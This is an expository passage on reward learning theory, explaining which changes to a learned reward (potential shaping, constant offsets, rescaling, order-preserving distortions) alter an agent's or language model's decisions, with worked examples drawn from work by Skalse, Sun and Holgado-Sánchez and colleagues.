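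Skalse and colleagues prove that, apart from changes to unreachable steps, only potential shaping shifts all returns equally. They take any two reward functions whose returns differ by a constant and reconstruct a potential that turns the first into the second. Trajectories that reach a state s by the same path have the same rewards up to s under each function, so the functions' returns from s onward must differ by the same amount on every continuation. The potential of each reachable state s is that difference, the first function's return minus the second's.

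Shaping doesn't affect an agent's choices either. An agent can choose by comparing the expected return of each action available in its current state, and shaping lowers all of these by the potential of that state. The potential can also differ between starting states. If it is 5 at one start and 1 at another, returns fall by 5 from the first and by 1 from the second, like the prompt-dependent offsets of language models. But the agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the expected return of every policy falls by the same amount, the average starting potential.

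### A constant at every step

Adding the same positive number to the reward at every step favours longer trajectories and can even lead an agent to avoid finishing its task. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a door. If the learned reward is 2 too high at every step, routes of three and five steps have returns of 3 and 5 instead of −3 and −5, and the robot would get an even higher return by never reaching the door.

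Adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change decisions if the task never ends and rewards are discounted, because every return rises by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). For c = 2 and γ = 0.9, that amount is 20. Adding 2 at every step is the same as potential shaping with a potential of −20 in every state, since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. Shaping can't produce the constant in the robot's task because the potential at the door has to be zero.

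### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out how far different kinds of data determine the reward function. The table gives their results for unlimited data from a fixed environment. A fragment is any part of a trajectory, and a lottery is a random draw of a trajectory with known probabilities.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every start |
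| Bradley–Terry choices between complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential k at every start |
| Bradley–Terry choices between fragments | None |
| Error-free choices between complete trajectories | Shaping as in the row above, a positive scale factor, and sometimes more |
| Error-free choices between fragments | A positive scale factor, and sometimes more |
| Preferences between lotteries | Shaping with the same potential k at every start, and a positive scale factor |

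In addition, none of these data determine the rewards of steps that can't occur.

The first two rows differ only in k, so anyone who knows the exact choice probabilities would learn only one more number, k, from a judge who could state exact returns.

Error-free choices reveal more about the reward function in some environments than in others. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stays in a single state and has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. If γ = 0.9, taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once. A perfect judge calls these equal, so any reward function that agrees with the judge must make the second reward 1.9 times the first, which leaves only the scale unknown.

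If every task ends after one step, with a reward of 0, 1 or 3, no combination of steps produces an informative tie. Rewards of 0, 2 and 3 give the same order, and even comparisons with an empty fragment show only that the lowest reward is zero.

### Moving to another environment

Shaping preserves the best policies in any environment, so it remains harmless if the agent moves to a new one. But the rewards of steps that were unreachable before the move may become harmful. For example, if a door was always locked while judges compared trajectories and someone later unlocks it, the comparisons don't constrain the reward the model gives to steps behind it. Rewards that generalise badly are an additional risk, because they can also lead to poor policies.

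When rewards depend on the outcome of each action, rewards inferred from an agent's behaviour can also be wrong in a new environment where the outcomes have different probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. The best policy depends only on the action's average reward, so rewards of 2 and 0 for the outcomes explain the behaviour as well as −8 and 10. If the first outcome has a probability of 90% in the new environment, the averages become 1.8 and −6.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that the new average could be any number. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem because each trajectory contains an actual outcome, so judges in effect evaluate the outcomes separately.

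### When chance is involved

A policy's expected return is the sum of each trajectory's return times its probability under that policy. The probabilities add up to 1, so adding a constant C to every return adds C to every policy's expected return. This doesn't change the order of the policies or the differences between their expected returns.

The exception is a decision that involves a number that wasn't learned from the comparisons. If the designer fixes the return of doing nothing at 0 and the learned returns are all 2 too low, an action with a true return of 1 scores −1, so the agent does nothing.

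A distortion that preserves only the order of returns can change decisions even when no return is compared with an outside number. Suppose three outcomes have true returns of 0, 1 and 3, and the agent can have either the middle one for certain or a coin flip between the other two. The coin flip is better because its average return is 1.5. If the learned returns are 0, 2 and 3, the order is still correct, but the agent takes the certain outcome because its learned return is 2 and the coin flip's average is still 1.5.

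If the gamble gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, it is better than the certain outcome under the true returns when 3p > 1, but under the learned returns only when 3p > 2. The agent therefore makes the wrong choice whenever p is between one third and two thirds, not just at even odds.

The turning point p depends on where the middle return lies between the other two. A shift or a positive rescaling doesn't move it, but any other distortion of the returns moves some turning point. This is essentially John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result on choices between lotteries. Such choices therefore reveal the relative gaps between returns without any assumption about judges' errors. For example, if a judge is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, the middle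 return is a third of the way from the worst to the best. However, people may not be able to answer such questions reliably.

Knowing the order of trajectories is enough to choose the best one when the agent is sure to get the trajectory it chooses, as with the two driving routes. It is also enough for choosing between two gambles if one is at least as likely as the other to reach or exceed any given return. For example, if both gambles return either 3 or 0, a 60% chance of 3 beats a 50% chance under any reward function that ranks 3 above 0.

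To guarantee the same decisions, a change to the rewards must preserve the order of whole trajectories, and preserving the order of individual steps isn't enough. Without discounting, a trajectory of two steps with rewards of 1 has a return of 2, which is less than the return of a single step with a reward of 3. Raising each 1 to 2 keeps the steps in order but gives the two-step trajectory a return of 4, so it now ranks above the single step.

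### Is the right order enough for language models?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for language models only needs to rank responses correctly, so the learned reward could be any increasing function of the true one. They accept that this may change the predicted preference probabilities, but write that "it won't affect optimization results". A correct ranking is also easier to achieve than accurate probabilities, so more methods are available. Their alternative to the Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison from that response alone. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward.

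Sun and colleagues are right that the order of the scores is enough for choosing among finished responses. If a language model writes sixteen answers and a program returns the one with the highest score, stretching the scores doesn't change which answer comes first. They also mention contextual bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly sees a situation and picks one option. There, the scores have to rank the options by their average reward. If an option can turn out well or badly, ranking its possible outcomes isn't enough, as the coin flip example shows.

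Their classifier shows how a method can get the order right and the gaps wrong. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and that half of each response's opponents have a reward of 0 and half a reward of 10. With unlimited Bradley–Terry choices and a separate score for each response, the results are:

| True reward | Probability of winning | Classifier's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | −1.10 |
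| 1 | 0.366 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.477 | −0.09 |

The order is correct, but a coin flip between the best and the worst response now averages −0.60, below the middle response's −0.55, so an agent using these rewards would wrongly prefer the middle response. The distortion depends on the opponents. If they all had a reward of 0, the classifier would recover the gaps exactly. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same choices would recover the gaps in both cases.

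Training a language model to maximise expected reward needs more than the order, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and a change that improves some answers can make others worse. If training could set the probabilities of responses separately for each prompt, the order would be enough, since the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response. With shared parameters, training may have to choose between a style of answer that gets a reward of 1 on every prompt and another that gets 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. That choice depends on the sizes of the rewards, as in the coin-flip problem.

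### Training with a penalty

The gaps matter more directly when training penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model. As before, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The table shows these probabilities for three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with β = 1.

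| True reward | Probability when trained on true reward | Learned reward | Probability when trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 2 | 0.259 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 3 | 0.705 |

The learned reward has the right order, but it more than doubles the probability of the middle response, and the average true reward falls from 2.65 to 2.38. The second policy stays closer to the reference model, so a smaller penalty offsets part of that loss. The objective that combines reward and penalty falls by 0.08.

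The ratio of two responses' probabilities under the trained policy is their ratio under the reference model times e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards, so an error in any gap changes the policy. Two reward functions give the same policy for a prompt only if they differ by a constant on that prompt's responses. Skalse and colleagues prove a closely related result for agents whose training rewards randomness in their actions. Potential shaping leaves these agents' policies unchanged, but rescaling the reward generally changes them.

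Sun and colleagues' claim is nearly true when the penalty is weak. With β = 0.1, both reward functions in the table produce policies that give the best response more than 99.99% of the time. With a very strong penalty, both policies stay close to the reference model, so the reward makes little difference. The size of the reward gaps matters most when the penalty is between these extremes.

Noisy labels also make it harder to guarantee even the order. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels must also order most pairs correctly. If it agrees with 99.75% of labels, and judges are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair, their bound guarantees the correct order for 75% of pairs. Adding the error rates gives a stronger guarantee, since at most 2.6% of labels are wrong and the model disagrees with at most 0.25%, so it must order at least 97% of pairs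 correctly. The bigger problem is the assumption that the model agrees with nearly all labels. In their own example of pairs from the same prompt, judges mislabel about a third, and no model can agree with almost all new labels when they are that noisy.

### Judges who are sharper or noisier than assumed

A uniform error in the assumed noise level rescales every gap, as noted earlier. If judges in fact prefer A to B with probability σ(b × gap), where b is above 1 for sharper judges and below 1 for noisier ones, a reward model that uses the standard formula learns

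Ĝ(τ) = b G(τ) + C

if the other conditions hold. For the two driving routes, judges with b = 2 choose the city route 64.6% of the time instead of 57.4%, and the model learns a gap of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

Multiplying every return by a positive constant b doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that only maximises expected return. For example, a coin flip between returns of 0 and 3 is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than a certain return of 1. Doubling the returns makes the coin flip worth 3 and the certain outcome worth 2, so the coin flip is still better.

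With a penalty, b changes the policy, because multiplying the rewards by b has the same effect as dividing β by b. In the example with three responses, b = 2 raises the probability of the best response from 0.844 to 0.980. Doubling β would exactly undo this. Developers who choose β based on how the trained model behaves may correct for the scale without knowing b.

The scale also matters when the learned reward is combined with something measured in fixed units. Suppose an agent can raise an outcome's return from 1 to 3 by giving up something worth a fixed 1.5. The improvement is worth 2, so the agent should make the trade. If the judges were noisier than assumed, with b = 0.5, the learned improvement is only 1 and the agent refuses. The same can happen when designers add a hand-written penalty to a learned reward.

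### Combining several values

The scale is a particular concern for Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, because they combine separately learned rewards into a weighted sum. Their second proposition gives a condition under which the combination ranks trajectories correctly. For each value i, the learned return must equal b times the true return plus a constant Kᵢ. Each value may have its own constant, but b must be positive and the same for all of them. The proof takes one line:

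Σ wᵢ (b Gᵢ + Kᵢ) = b Σ wᵢ Gᵢ + Σ wᵢ Kᵢ.

The last term is the same for every trajectory, and multiplying by a positive b doesn't change the order, so the learned and true rewards rank trajectories the same way for any weights wᵢ. If each value had its own factor bᵢ, the weights would in effect become wᵢbᵢ, and the ranking would match that of a person with different priorities.

Their two-route example, in which a driver gives time twice the weight of fuel, shows how easily this can happen. In the table, efficiency is the negative of time and sustainability is the negative of fuel.

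| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| City, sustainability halved | −1.8 | −1.0 | −4.6 |
| Motorway, sustainability halved | −2.1 | −0.6 | −4.8 |

The motorway wins with the original numbers, but the city route wins if we halve the sustainability scale. Shrinking that scale by more than 25% reverses the choice. Halving both scales would leave the motorway ahead, at −2.7 to the city route's −2.8, and so would adding 10 to both routes' sustainability.

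Such an error could come from judges who find fuel consumption harder to assess than time. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model for sustainability with b = 1 pick the motorway as more sustainable 69% of the time. With b = 0.5, they pick it 60% of the time, and the reward model learns half the true gap. Checking the order of each value's reward separately would not reveal the error, because the learned sustainability reward still ranks the motorway first. Ratings can cause the same error if one point on the scale stands for a larger difference in fuel than in time.

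Exact soft labels avoid the problem because they make b equal to 1 for every value. In practice, a common factor across values is a strong assumption. Whenever one route is better on one value and worse on another, some weights make the two totals almost equal, and then even a small difference in scale between the values can reverse the choice.

The weights have no meaning without units. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result of combining values depends on how each one is measured. In their route-choice simulation, they divide each feature by its total along the most costly path, which puts fuel, discomfort and time on similar scales. This convention is reasonable, but the same weights would mean something different under another one.

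If the weights are also learned, as when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer them from drivers' routes, they can compensate for an error in scale. With the sustainability reward halved, weights of 2 and 2 give totals of −5.6 and −5.4, the same totals as the original weights give with the correct rewards. The predicted routes would be right, but the driver would seem to care equally about time and fuel when time counts twice as much.

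How serious this is depends on what the learned reward is used for. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction for rewards inferred from behaviour. Such a reward needs to match the agent's real intentions if the aim is to understand what the agent wants, but not if the aim is only to imitate the agent.
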